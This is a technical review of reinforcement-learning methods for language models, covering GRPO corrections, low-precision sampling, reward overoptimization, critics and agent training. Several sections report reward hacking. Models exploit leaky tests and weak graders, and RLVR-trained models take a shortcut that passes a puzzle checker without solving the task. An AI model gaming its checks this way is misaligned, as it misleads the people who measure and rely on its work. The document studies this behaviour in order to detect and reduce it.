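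Marek and Ryabinin asked why such small differences do so much harm when SFT on text from a different model is stable. They start with a case where every answer earns a reward of 1, so there is nothing to learn and the pushes on different tokens should cancel. Suppose the trainer gives two tokens a probability of 0.5 each, but the sampler, because of its rounding, picks the first 60% of the time. Picking the first token pushes its score up by 0.5, and picking the second pushes it down by 0.5. The average push is 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.1, which moves the trainer toward the sampler's mistake. The trainer then sends its new weights to the sampler, which adds the same rounding bias again. Ordinary SFT has no such loop because its examples stay the same throughout training.

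Subtracting the group's mean reward shrinks this drift but doesn't eliminate it, since a promising opening still has a positive expected advantage. Truncation reintroduces some of the drift. Score centering subtracts the average push itself. In the example, the pushes become +0.4 and −0.6, so their average is 0.6 × 0.4 − 0.4 × 0.6 = 0. The average covers the whole vocabulary, but recording the sampler's 128 most likely tokens was enough and added less than 1% to the running time.

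To test the method, they trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on mathematics while storing the sampler's numbers in coarser and coarser formats. The cache in the table holds intermediate results for earlier tokens, and the figures are accuracy on the training problems:

| Sampler | No correction | Masked | Truncated | Score centering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | 58% | similar | similar | similar |
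| With a 4-bit floating-point cache | collapses within 200 steps | collapses late | 51% | 52% |
| 8-bit integers, 4-bit integer cache | below 5% | below 5% | 12% | 30% |

With a mild mismatch, no correction was needed, at least for 800 steps. Truncation was enough in the middle case, and score centering was clearly best only in the last. The results differed for stale answers. When a small model's sampler got new weights only every 64 steps, the best methods combined score centering with truncation or masking. Training with PPO's or DAPO's clipping withstood stale answers but collapsed under coarse rounding, presumably because clipping limits how far the policy moves, and rounding errors don't come from that movement.

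These short runs use deliberately harsh conditions to stand in for mild mismatch in long ones. If drift accumulates, a short run can look safe in a setting that would ruin a long one. That would explain a disagreement that Marek and Ryabinin mention: one group found 8-bit sampling stable with token-level importance sampling alone, while Microsoft's runs diverged even with 16-bit sampling. Nobody has yet shown this effect directly at full scale. But the problem is central. In *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, Lambert (2026) describes reinforcement learning at the leading laboratories as mostly a matter of engineering, stability and throughput.

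### Which corrections survive controlled tests?

Each of these papers compared its method with a baseline its authors set up. *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested the corrections one at a time in a single program. It used Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, both base and aligned (already post-trained), and varied the difficulty of the training problems.

Most corrections helped only in some settings. Raising the upper clipping bound improved the aligned models but did little for the base models, or even hurt them, probably because only about 0.3% of the base models' tokens ever reached the bound. The best upper bound was 0.32 above 1 for the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.28 above 1 for the larger one. Per-token averaging worked better for base models, but GRPO's original per-answer averaging worked better for aligned ones in most settings. Leaving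 out truncated answers helped when answers were limited to 8,000 tokens, but much less at 20,000, where most truncated answers were endless repetition rather than unfinished reasoning.

Dropping the standard deviation helped on easy problems, where nearly all rewards are equal and the divisor becomes tiny, but made no difference on hard ones. The most reliable version subtracted the group's mean and divided by the standard deviation of the whole batch, which keeps the scale steady without giving some prompts extra weight. Lite PPO combines that normalization with per-token averaging and PPO's ordinary clipped loss, without a critic. Its average score on six mathematics benchmarks was higher than those of both GRPO and DAPO, and it has fewer parts than DAPO.

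Khatri and colleagues asked whether such differences last as training grows. They spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours, mostly on an 8-billion-parameter model, and fitted each run's accuracy R to a curve:

R − R₀ = (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

C is the computation used so far and R₀ is the starting accuracy. A is the accuracy ceiling the run approaches, C_mid is the computation needed for half the total gain, and B sets how steep the climb is. A correction that raises A lets the model reach a higher accuracy, while one that improves only B or C_mid lets it approach the same ceiling with less computation. Three repeats of one recipe gave ceilings within about 0.02 of each other, so a smaller difference between two recipes is weak evidence that one has a higher ceiling.

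The baseline was GRPO with DAPO's clipping and no KL penalty. Replacing its clipped loss with GSPO or CISPO raised the ceiling substantially, and so did computing the output layer in 32-bit precision, which lifted the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Excluding uninformative groups from the average also helped, as did retiring prompts that the policy already solved at least 90% of the time. Performance was about the same whether advantages were normalized by group, by batch or not at all. It also changed little when the number of answers per prompt varied from 8 to 32 with the total number of answers fixed.

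Khatri and colleagues then combined the best options into a recipe called ScaleRL and removed them one at a time. This time, almost none of the removals changed the ceiling. Going back to DAPO's loss mainly slowed improvement, with B falling from 2.01 to 1.77. The 32-bit output layer made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model but still helped a larger mixture-of-experts model.

The two sets of results are consistent if several corrections address the same underlying problem. CISPO limits the harm from noisy ratios and the 32-bit layer makes them less noisy, so a run that has one needs the other less. This also explains how a paper can accurately report a large gain from a technique that doesn't help another team, whose system already corrects the problem in a different way. Khatri and colleagues recommend keeping the apparently redundant parts because they make training less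 sensitive to its settings. That seems sensible for a run that costs millions of dollars, but less so for a small experiment.

Nearly all of these tests used Qwen models on mathematics, which is another reason for caution. Liu, Chen and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B on five benchmarks before any reinforcement learning. It averaged 38.2% on the questions alone and 0.0% when they wrapped the questions in DeepSeek-R1's template. A training run that begins with an unsuitable template can therefore gain dozens of points by recovering what the model could already do, and an algorithm that recovers it faster would seem better at improving the model's mathematics. Khatri and colleagues' results are less exposed to this problem because they fine-tuned their model first and tested a large mixture-of-experts model from another family, Llama 4.

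### What each correction depends on

The corrections apply under different conditions:

| Correction | When it matters |
|---|---|
| Loss averaging | Any method whose answers differ in length, including PPO |
| Rules for overlong answers | Any method that samples up to a limit |
| Changing or dropping the standard deviation | Group baselines, mainly on easy prompts |
| Filtering or replacing uninformative groups | Group baselines with right-or-wrong rewards |
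| Higher upper clipping bound | Clipped losses with several steps per batch |
| Routing Replay | Mixtures of experts |
| GSPO's and CISPO's treatment of ratios | Reused or stale answers, especially with mixtures of experts |
| 32-bit output layer | Engines that disagree numerically |
| Truncation, masking, score centering | Low-precision sampling or asynchronous training |

Only the standard deviation and the uninformative groups are problems specific to GRPO's design. Much of the lower half of the table applies to any policy-gradient method when a team trains a large mixture of experts asynchronously, because the answers come from a slightly different model than the one being updated. A team that trains a small conventional model synchronously, with one gradient step per batch, can ignore most of it.

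## Which problems returned under every algorithm?

Many corrections to GRPO matter only for certain model architectures or training systems, but three older problems appeared under PPO, DPO and GRPO alike. Policies raised the reward without getting better, answers grew longer than necessary, and methods that worked on one model failed on another. The causes often differed between algorithms, so a remedy that worked with one did not always work with the next.

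### Measuring overoptimization

Finding the point where a rising reward stops meaning better answers would require human judgments from many stages of training, which are expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human labelers with a "gold" reward model, the 6-billion-parameter one from InstructGPT. They used its labels on 100,000 pairs of answers to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, then optimized policies against the proxies and scored the resulting answers with the gold model.

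As optimization continued, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, these formulas fit the gold score R:

PPO: R = d(α − β log d)

Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Best-of-n leaves the policy unchanged, samples n answers and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. In both formulas, α sets how fast quality improves at first and β sets how strongly overoptimization pulls it down. (This β is not the coefficient of the KL penalty.)

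PPO's gold score peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.4, the peak comes at a KL of 20 and a gold score of 1.8. If β is 0.3 instead, the peak moves to a KL of 106 and a gold score of 3.1. In the PPO experiments, larger proxy reward models had a smaller β and about the same α, so a somewhat better reward model let the policy move much further before the gold score fell.

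Random noise in the proxy cannot explain the fall by itself. Suppose the proxy score is true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. Half of any apparent gain is then real, so quality keeps rising. For quality to fall, the relationship between score and quality has to break down on answers unlike those in the reward model's training data.

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the KL penalty did little more than stopping earlier would have done, because the gold score at a given KL divergence was about the same with or without it. They warn that this result may depend on other settings. Their formula also predicts that covering the same total distance d in k rounds, with the reward model retrained on fresh labels each round, adds βd log k to the gold score. They did not test this prediction, which must fail once the rounds become very short.

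More preference data also helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold score grew roughly with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. If the gain is proportional to √(log M), going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the gain by only about 40%. In their theory, the optimal KL divergence grows with log M, so ten times as many comparisons raise it by about 2.3 units. They tested best-of-n and reweighted samples rather than trained policies.

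Both studies treat the gold model's judgments as correct by definition, so they leave out the errors human labelers can make by preferring answers that only look good.

### The same curve without a reward model

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested whether this problem still occurs with DPO, IPO and SLiC. SLiC's loss stops widening the gap between two answers once it is large enough. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using seven values of the KL coefficient for each loss.

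As the policies moved further from the reference model, their summaries' win rates, as judged by GPT-4, rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues' formula for PPO fit these win rates too. The policies with the loosest KL limits did best after a quarter of one pass over the data, so a team that saves only the final model could miss its best one. IPO and the larger models were less prone to this decline.

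The cause is different, though. PPO samples answers that the reward model scores too highly and then reinforces them. DPO doesn't sample answers, but its loss doesn't determine the probability of answers missing from the dataset, such as D in the earlier example, so the policy can drift toward answers that nobody has judged.

Stopping early and limiting KL still help with DPO, but an engineer gets less warning that quality is falling. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues found, as Tang and colleagues had, that ranking accuracy was a poor guide to quality among models of the same size, and the training loss was no better. DPO also has no reward model to retrain, so the equivalent remedy is to collect new comparisons of the current policy's answers, as Meta did for Llama 3.

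### Tests that accept wrong answers

A verifier applies the same rule however far the policy moves, but that rule can accept wrong answers. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) cites an audit of two public collections of programming tasks, in which 25% to 28.5% of the audited tasks accepted at least one wrong solution.

The damage depends on the kind of error. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained models on sums with decimals and deliberately added faults to an otherwise exact checker:

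| Fault in the checker | Effect on true accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random mistakes | Slower progress, similar final result |
| Rejects correct answers in one common format | Slower progress, similar final result |
| Accepts answers that are nearly right | Progress stops early |
| Accepts any answer containing a certain polite word | Progress stops early |
| Accepts any answer containing a certain programming word | Collapse to near zero |

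A checker's random mistakes average out, and a model can learn to avoid a format that the checker wrongly rejects. When the checker accepted near misses, almost every answer earned the reward by about step 50, so GRPO had few differences in reward to compare. The two keywords had different effects because each came with a different style of answer. With the polite word, the model opened its answer politely and then mostly calculated correctly, but with the programming word, it wrote imitation program output containing an arbitrary number.

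A checker's error rate before training was a poor predictor of the outcome. In one comparison, a fault that caused fewer errors led to collapse, while one that caused more errors only stopped progress early.

Flaws that occur naturally in tests may do less harm. Zhang used GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 short Python problems. One version of the reward used the original tests, about three per problem, and the other used about a hundred generated tests per problem. The original tests were weaker and inflated the reward by 8.4 points, but the two groups of models finished only 0.2 points apart on held-out problems. Wrong programs passed the original tests about as often at the start of training as at the end, and the untrained model had already written the same kinds of wrong programs. Training therefore seems to have selected existing mistakes rather than introduced new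 ones, at least over 400 steps.

Another experiment suggests the opposite. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) asked models to solve logic puzzles by writing a general rule for which trains travel east. A checker that tests the answer only on the trains in the puzzle also accepts a list of the eastbound ones. The researchers detected this shortcut by renaming the trains and checking the same answer again, which makes a list fail but doesn't affect a general rule.

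GPT-5, Olmo 3 and other models trained with RLVR sometimes took the shortcut, whereas GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Ministral never did. GPT-5-mini took it 0 times at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium and 84 at high. These models differ in many ways besides RLVR, but a controlled experiment with two copies of one model provides stronger evidence. The copy trained with the weak checker took the shortcut increasingly often, while the copy trained with the renaming test did not.

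*Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) offers an explanation for such disagreements. In the exact solution to the KL-penalized objective, equally rewarded answers keep their original proportions, as A and D did in the toy example. A wrong answer that the verifier accepts therefore doesn't become more likely relative to the right one. But in a real network, all prompts share the same weights, so what the model learns from one prompt affects its answers to others.

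In one experiment, a tiny model trained on 64 multiplication problems with a verifier that accepted one wrong answer to each. Before training, about 13% of accepted answers were wrong. When each problem had its own acceptable wrong answer, training cut this share to 2.5%, because the verifier penalized the same mistake on the other 63 problems. When all 64 problems had the same acceptable wrong answer, the share averaged 16% but varied widely between runs. Whether training raised or lowered the share depended partly on the learning rate, but at every learning rate that worked, a widely accepted mistake ended up more common than a rarely accepted one.

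This explanation would fit both larger studies. A model can usually exploit a gap in one programming problem's tests only on that problem, while listing the examples works in every puzzle of its kind. The explanation is still a hypothesis, but it suggests first repairing the flaws that reward the same mistake across many prompts. In the multiplication experiment, two repairs removed the same number of verifier errors, but the resulting true accuracies differed by up to 38 points.

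### When a language model does the grading

Programs cannot check medical advice or essays, and Lambert notes that current reinforcement learning relies heavily on language models to grade such work. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) finds that even in mathematics, rule-based checkers often reject correct answers, and that model-based checkers are more accurate on a fixed set of answers but easier for a policy to exploit.

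In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO on medical and scientific questions. Each question came with a rubric, a weighted list of things a good answer should do. GPT-4o-mini, a weak grader, graded the answers in some runs, and GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger one, graded them in others. Three leading models then checked the grading.

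With the weak grader, the reward rose sharply while the panel's scores leveled off. Among the medical criteria that the weak grader newly marked as satisfied, the share that all three panel members rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With the strong grader, that share stayed between 15% and 21%. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the model trained with the weak grader peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. Gao and colleagues had measured the same rise and fall under PPO, where a larger reward model helped much as the better grader did here.

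A better grader couldn't fix flaws in the rubric. In the medical run with the strong grader, judges preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but the same judges preferred the original model's answer on 78.4% when they didn't. On a seven-point scale, completeness had risen by 1.07 points, while factual correctness had fallen by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. About 90% of the rubrics' weight went to things an answer should include, so training gave the policy little reward for leaving anything out. Each configuration had only one training run, but in all four the trained model did worse than the original when judged without the rubric.

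### Why answers grow longer

Answer length was a problem long before rubrics. In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal and others found that much of PPO's reward gain came from longer answers. Even training with a reward based only on length reproduced most of the improvement over supervised fine-tuning alone.

Gao and colleagues describe two ways a reward model can come to favor length. Longer answers may be better within the range covered by the training data, but not beyond it. Or informative answers may tend to be longer, even though adding words without adding information doesn't improve an answer.

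DPO learns the same preference for long answers directly from its pairs. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Park and others in which DPO kept making answers longer after their quality had stopped improving, because it amplified this preference. In Rafailov and colleagues' own experiments, length explained more of the implicit reward in weaker models, which suggests that a model with limited capacity learns the easiest pattern first. Correcting the loss for length did not prevent overoptimization, so length was only one of the patterns that DPO could exploit.

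In GRPO, averaging the loss over each answer separately gave long wrong answers too small a penalty. But longer answers also helped DeepSeek-R1-Zero solve harder problems. An engineer who sees answers growing longer therefore has to find the cause before choosing a remedy:

| Cause | Remedy |
|---|---|
| Reward model favors long answers | Retrain it on pairs matched for length |
| Preferred answers in the dataset are longer | Balance the pairs or correct for length in the loss |
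| Loss under-penalizes long wrong answers | Change how it averages over tokens |
| Rubric mostly rewards including things | Add criteria for errors and padding |
| Longer reasoning solves more problems | None needed, unless the cost is too high |

Mahmoud and colleagues had not yet tested the remedy for rubrics, but it is a reasonable next step. A general length penalty would reduce the symptom in every row, but in the last row it could also make the model worse.

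### What does the starting model contribute?

Reinforcement learning can only reinforce answers that the policy sometimes gives. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025), Yue and others asked whether RLVR gives a model new abilities or makes it use its old ones more reliably. They compared models by pass@k, the share of problems a model answers correctly at least once in k attempts.

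A made-up case shows why k matters. A base model solves one problem 50% of the time and another 1% of the time. Training raises the first figure to 95% and lowers the second to zero:

| | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25.5% | 96% |
| After training | 47.5% | 50% |

Yue and others found this kind of reversal in several model families. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models solved more problems with many. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about nine points at 128 attempts. Li, Pandey and Chen note that this is consistent with the view of RLVR as a filter that favors accepted answers without adding new ones.

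There are two reasons not to treat the result as a limit on reinforcement learning. First, with hundreds of attempts, a model can reach the right number through bad reasoning, so pass@k may overstate what the base model can do. Second, longer training gave a different result. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu and others at Nvidia trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on a broad mix of tasks. They kept the KL penalty and periodically reset the reference model. The trained model solved some problems that the starting model never solved, however many attempts it had. Sharpening existing abilities therefore describes many RLVR runs, but not all.

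In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao and others showed how much a result can depend on the starting model. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, rewarding correct answers raised its MATH-500 accuracy by 29.1 points, rewarding wrong answers by 24.1, and rewarding answers at random by 21.4. Spurious rewards like the last two often did not improve Llama and OLMo models.

Random rewards should push the policy in no particular direction on average. Zhang reports that Shao and others traced Qwen's gain from them to clipping. The upper bound limits unlikely tokens the most, as the ByteDance team had also noticed, so clipping can favor whatever the model already tends to do. Qwen often reasoned by writing code, a habit associated with correct answers, and training made it more common. Another model may not improve when its habits are strengthened.

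In *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), Wu and others argued that Qwen had probably seen some of the benchmark's problems during pretraining. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards produced steady gains. Egashira and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Zhu and Kang in which randomizing the reference answers made performance collapse, while using another model's wrong answers as references reduced the gains. Correct rewards matter, but a higher score for Qwen on a benchmark it may have seen in pretraining is weak evidence that it learned mathematics from the reward.

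The dependence on model and data doesn't require strange rewards. Xie, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Design Choices of Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, trained three small models on two mathematics datasets with a very simple method. It sampled one answer per prompt and used the reward of 1 or 0 directly, without a baseline. These are accuracies on test problems:

| Model | GSM8K | MATH |
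|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0% → 45% | 22% → 27% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2% → 46% | 9% → 27% |
| OLMo 2 1B | 0% → 60% | 19% → 19% |

OLMo gained the most on one dataset and nothing on the other. Replacing the reward with GRPO's advantage added between 0 and 10 points, so the model and dataset mattered much more than that part of the algorithm. Some of the gains on GSM8K probably came from learning the expected answer format, because a Qwen2.5 chat model of the same size scored 19.6% without further training in Li's comparison of DPO variants. Testing only one of these six combinations could have made the same method look either very effective or useless.

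### Checks for any algorithm

An independent measure of quality is useful only if it can diverge from the reward. In Mahmoud and colleagues' runs, the training grader's score was highest at or near the last checkpoint, even when the panel's score had peaked much earlier. But a panel that used the same rubric could not reveal what the rubric left out, so judges without the rubric were needed. For programming, an engineer can keep a separate set of tests out of the reward, as Zhang did.

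Some checks can begin before training. Zhang sampled 16 answers to each problem from the untrained model and counted those that passed the weak tests but failed the strong ones. These counts predicted which problems would later reward wrong programs, with a rank correlation of 0.80. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) recommends stress-testing the verifier before any training. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) audits some of the answers for correctness during training and uses the results to adjust the updates.

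Someone also has to read the answers. Egashira and colleagues could not have learned from a reward curve that one keyword came with sound arithmetic and the other with text that imitated program output. The highest-scoring answers and those that have grown longest are especially useful to read, because an exploited reward is likely to show there.

Best-of-n finds the answers that a reward ranks highest among n samples, without any training. For n = 1,000, its KL divergence from the original policy is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9. PPO used far more KL for the same improvement, but Gao and colleagues found that the relationship between proxy and gold scores was similar for the two methods. An engineer can therefore expect trouble from training on a reward if the answers it ranks highest are bad. Zhang cites a 2026 study by Zhou in which selecting answers with a language-model judge inflated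 scores in the same way as training against that judge.

Best-of-n is also a hard baseline for the trained model to beat. It roughly matched DPO on dialogue in the original DPO experiments. A trained model that only matches best-of-n uses less compute per answer, but matching it is not evidence that the model can solve problems the starting model could not.

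## Which discarded methods came back or stayed in use?

By early 2025, the newest recipes for reasoning models had no critic and made little or no use of reward models and preference pairs. Practical knowledge about all three remained useful, however. In 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai trained one of the leading open models with a critic again, and DPO and learned rewards remained in use in recipes built around verifiers.

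### Why PPO failed on long reasoning

The case against the critic rested partly on PPO runs with bad settings. In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) trained a model to reason at length using two common RLHF practices, a λ of 0.95 and a critic initialized from the reward model. As soon as training started, answers became much shorter and accuracy on AIME problems fell. The reward didn't favor short answers, because the verifier only compared final results. But earlier tokens in an answer tended to have higher advantages.

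The copied critic caused this pattern. As Huang and colleagues' example showed, a reward model's outputs before the end of an answer can be far too low. Suppose such a critic predicts −4, −2 and 0 at the three tokens of a wrong answer, which then earns a reward of 0. With λ at 0.95, the tokens get advantages of 3.9, 2 and 0, so training reinforces the start of the answer even though the answer was wrong. Yuan and colleagues blame this bias for the drop in length.

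The second problem was in the critic's training. A critic can learn from the actual reward alone, but PPO implementations often train it on a blend of the reward and its own later forecasts, using the same λ as for the policy. In a long answer, the critic then learns its early forecasts almost entirely from later ones, which may be wrong too.

Yuan and colleagues made one change for each problem. They first trained the critic alone on answers from a fixed SFT policy until its predictions stabilized, then saved it for use in all later runs. They also set the critic's λ to 1, so that it learned from actual rewards, and left the policy's λ at 0.95. Together, the changes raised PPO's score on AIME from 5.6% to 49.0%, and removing either one lowered the score.

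The argument that using different values of λ for the policy and the value model adds no bias to the policy's updates holds for the forecast subtracted as a baseline. But when the policy's λ is below 1, its advantages also include later forecasts, and errors in those can push the policy in the wrong direction.

The first remedy, training the critic before the policy, was partly a rediscovery. Zheng and colleagues had recommended it in 2023, when answers were short and a poorly initialized critic did less damage. Starting the critic as a copy of the reward model had worked well enough for InstructGPT, but it worked poorly for long answers.

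### Trusting the critic less

A simpler remedy is to set λ to 1 for the policy as well, so that the critic's errors add noise but no bias. In DeepSeek's own comparison, PPO nearly matched GRPO at this setting. In *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (2025), Hu and others trained Qwen2.5-32B using PPO with this setting and no KL penalty, and beat DeepSeek's published results for the same base model in about a tenth of the training steps.

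*VAPO* (2025), by Yue and others at ByteDance, made λ depend on the length of the answer, l:

λ = 1 − 1/(αl)

When α is 0.5, λ is 0.998 for an answer of 1,000 tokens and 0.9998 for one of 10,000. In both cases, the final reward reaches the first token with a weight of about 0.14. A larger α reduces reliance on the critic's forecasts. When α is 1.5, the weight is about 0.51.

VAPO scored 60% on AIME 2024, ten points more than DAPO reached from the same base model. But VAPO also adopted DAPO's higher clipping bound and per-token averaging and made other changes, so the whole gain can't be attributed to its critic. The results do show that critics can work on long reasoning.

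### Why agents brought the critic back

A model working as an agent alternates between writing commands and reading their results, sometimes for hundreds of turns. GRPO needs several attempts at the same task and can't use any of them until the slowest has finished. In asynchronous training, the attempts that finish early become stale while they wait. Outside a simulation, there may be only one attempt to learn from, for example when a user makes a request once.

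Z.ai trained its earlier GLM models with GRPO but switched to PPO for GLM-5.2. According to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, the tasks ran so long that the team divided each attempt into pieces, which made it hard to average over a group. PPO avoids this problem because its critic can evaluate each attempt separately.

*Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes SAO, a method Z.ai used in training the 750-billion-parameter model GLM-5.2. SAO generates one answer per prompt and trains on it as soon as it is finished. To handle answers generated by an older version of the model, it uses masked importance sampling, with bounds of 0.7 and 6 on the importance ratio in the mathematics experiments.

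With a single attempt there is no group average to rely on, so the critic has to be accurate. Hou and colleagues pretrained it on a large amount of data and updated it twice for every update of the policy. They also froze its attention layers, the parts that relate tokens to one another, because these caused most of the instability in its training. Ordinary GAE would treat text that the model reads but doesn't write, such as the output of a program, as if the policy had chosen each token. SAO skips that text and compares the critic's forecast at the last token of one command with its forecast at the first token of the next.

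They tested SAO on a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that could run Python while solving mathematics problems, and separately on software repairs from SWE-Bench Verified. Every batch contained 128 attempts, which GRPO divided into 16 groups of eight. The scores are in percent:

| Test | Before | GRPO | GRPO with SAO's masking | SAO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 80.4 | 84.2 | 93.5 | 97.3 |
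| BeyondAIME | 53.3 | 54.8 | 70.8 | 74.8 |
| HMMT, November 2025 | 75.2 | 76.0 | 84.0 | 88.3 |
| IMOAnswerBench | 53.3 | 55.8 | 70.0 | 74.0 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 23.0 | – | 27.0 | 29.8 |

The masking accounts for most of the gain in mathematics. Plain GRPO collapsed after about 160 steps, and its scores come from just before the collapse. Replacing groups with a critic added about four more points in mathematics and 2.8 in programming, but this advantage appeared only after about 400 steps, so a shorter run would have missed it.

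Removing parts of SAO shows how much the quality of the critic matters:

| Version | AIME 2025 | BeyondAIME |
|---|---|---|
| SAO | 97.3 | 74.8 |
| One critic update per policy update | 95.0 | 69.8 |
| Attention layers trained too | 90.6 | 74.5 |
| VAPO without SAO's masking | 91.3 | 69.0 |
| Average of a prompt's last eight rewards instead of a critic | 79.8 | 55.3 |

The last version ended roughly where training had begun. VAPO, which had made the critic work in one training system, collapsed in another after about 90 steps. Hou and colleagues also tried the simpler method of giving all the tokens in a turn the same advantage, but after 400 steps it did worse than giving each token its own.

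The critic's pretraining is hard for outsiders to copy, since Z.ai has published neither the pretrained critic nor the process behind it. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Li²SAO*, rebuilt SAO without that stage and compared it with GRPO on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. They used three years of AIME problems, solved either in plain text or with a Python interpreter. These are the leads of the rebuilt SAO over GRPO, in points:

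| | Step 100 | Step 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | −9.9 | −1.7 |
| With Python | −6.0 | +1.4 |

They trace the slow start to the critic. Explained variance measures how well the critic predicts rewards: 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than always predicting the average, and negative values are worse than predicting the average. When the policy began to learn at step 10, the critic's explained variance was about −3 for plain text and −5 for tool use. It didn't reach zero until about step 30 or 36. Later, the critic helped more with tool use, where each attempt contains several decisions to credit or blame.

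Their remedy is to begin with GRPO. While the critic is still inaccurate, the policy trains on group advantages, and the critic learns to predict how far each answer's reward will be above or below the group's average. Without subtracting the average, the critic could reduce its error by learning which problems are easy. Once its predictions pass two accuracy tests, training switches permanently to one attempt per prompt. This version matched or beat GRPO early on and finished higher than the rebuilt SAO. GRPO is therefore a useful first stage for a team without Z.ai's pretrained critic.

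*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai kept SAO when it scaled up GLM-5.2's recipe for its next model. But adoption is weaker evidence than a controlled comparison. *Dual-Loop Agent Specialization* (2026) describes another agent project with an SAO-style critic, and calls the choice a reasonable engineering trade-off, not evidence that the critic is better than GRPO in general.

### When does a critic pay for itself?

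Most comparisons of PPO and GRPO use a single batch size. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) varied it across more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. The rest used two standard simulated control tasks, balancing a pendulum and making a two-legged "cheetah" run. PPO and GRPO used the same loss but computed advantages differently. PPO used VAPO's rule for λ, with α at 0.1, 0.5 or 1.5.

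The language models were a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained on mathematics and a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model trained to complete tasks by typing commands in a terminal. The table shows average test scores in percent:

| Task and answers per update | GRPO | PPO, α = 0.1 | PPO, α = 0.5 | PPO, α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 4 | 40.3 | 42.4 | 43.0 | 41.5 |
| Mathematics, 16 | 43.3 | 44.7 | 45.2 | 44.3 |
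| Mathematics, 256 | 46.5 | 46.0 | 47.3 | 47.2 |
| Mathematics, 1,024 | 48.3 | 46.3 | 48.1 | 47.9 |
| Mathematics, 4,096 | 48.1 | 46.9 | 48.2 | 48.1 |
| Terminal, 128 | 29.1 | – | 33.8 | 32.0 |
| Terminal, 512 | 32.9 | – | 37.5 | 38.8 |
| Terminal, 2,048 | 38.9 | – | 39.1 | 38.5 |

PPO outperformed GRPO when batches were small, by up to 5.9 points on terminal tasks. At 2,048 attempts per update, the methods were level. In mathematics, GRPO overtook the version of PPO that relied most on the critic and caught up with the other two versions.

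The explanation has two parts. A small batch gives a noisy estimate of the direction in which the policy should move, and a critic reduces the noise. But an imperfect critic also tilts the estimate slightly, and no amount of sampling corrects the tilt. Wei and colleagues measure how closely an update points in the right direction by its cosine with the true gradient, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for an unrelated direction. For a batch of B attempts, the expected cosine is approximately

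c / √(1 + ν/B)

The alignment c is the cosine that a method would reach with unlimited samples, and ν is its noise. As an illustration, give PPO a c of 0.8 and a ν of 200, and GRPO a c of 1 and a ν of 1,000:

| Attempts per update | PPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.46 | 0.30 |
| 1,222 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| 10,000 | 0.79 | 0.95 |

With these numbers, GRPO overtakes PPO at about 1,222 attempts. More noise in both methods would move that point to a larger batch. A higher α would bring PPO's alignment closer to GRPO's, so PPO could stay competitive at larger batches.

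In the control tasks, Wei and colleagues could estimate the true gradient from about two million attempts, and the formula fit their measurements closely. Noise rose with the length of the task. For GRPO on the cheetah, ν was 144 when an attempt lasted 5 actions and 4,032 when it lasted 200. The batch size at which GRPO overtook PPO also grew. On the pendulum, with α at 0.1, it was 4 attempts when each lasted 5 actions, 256 at 25 actions, and 65,536 at 200. The explanation is less certain for the terminal agents because they did not measure gradients this way in those tasks.

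A critic also takes computation to train. On terminal tasks, PPO with 128 attempts per update did about as well as GRPO with 512, using 91 GPU-hours instead of 342. The PPO figure excludes about 50 GPU-hours of critic pretraining, which was shared by every PPO run on those tasks. Even with all 50 hours added, the PPO run used less than half as much computation as GRPO. At 2,048 attempts, however, GRPO matched PPO with 18% to 29% less computation.

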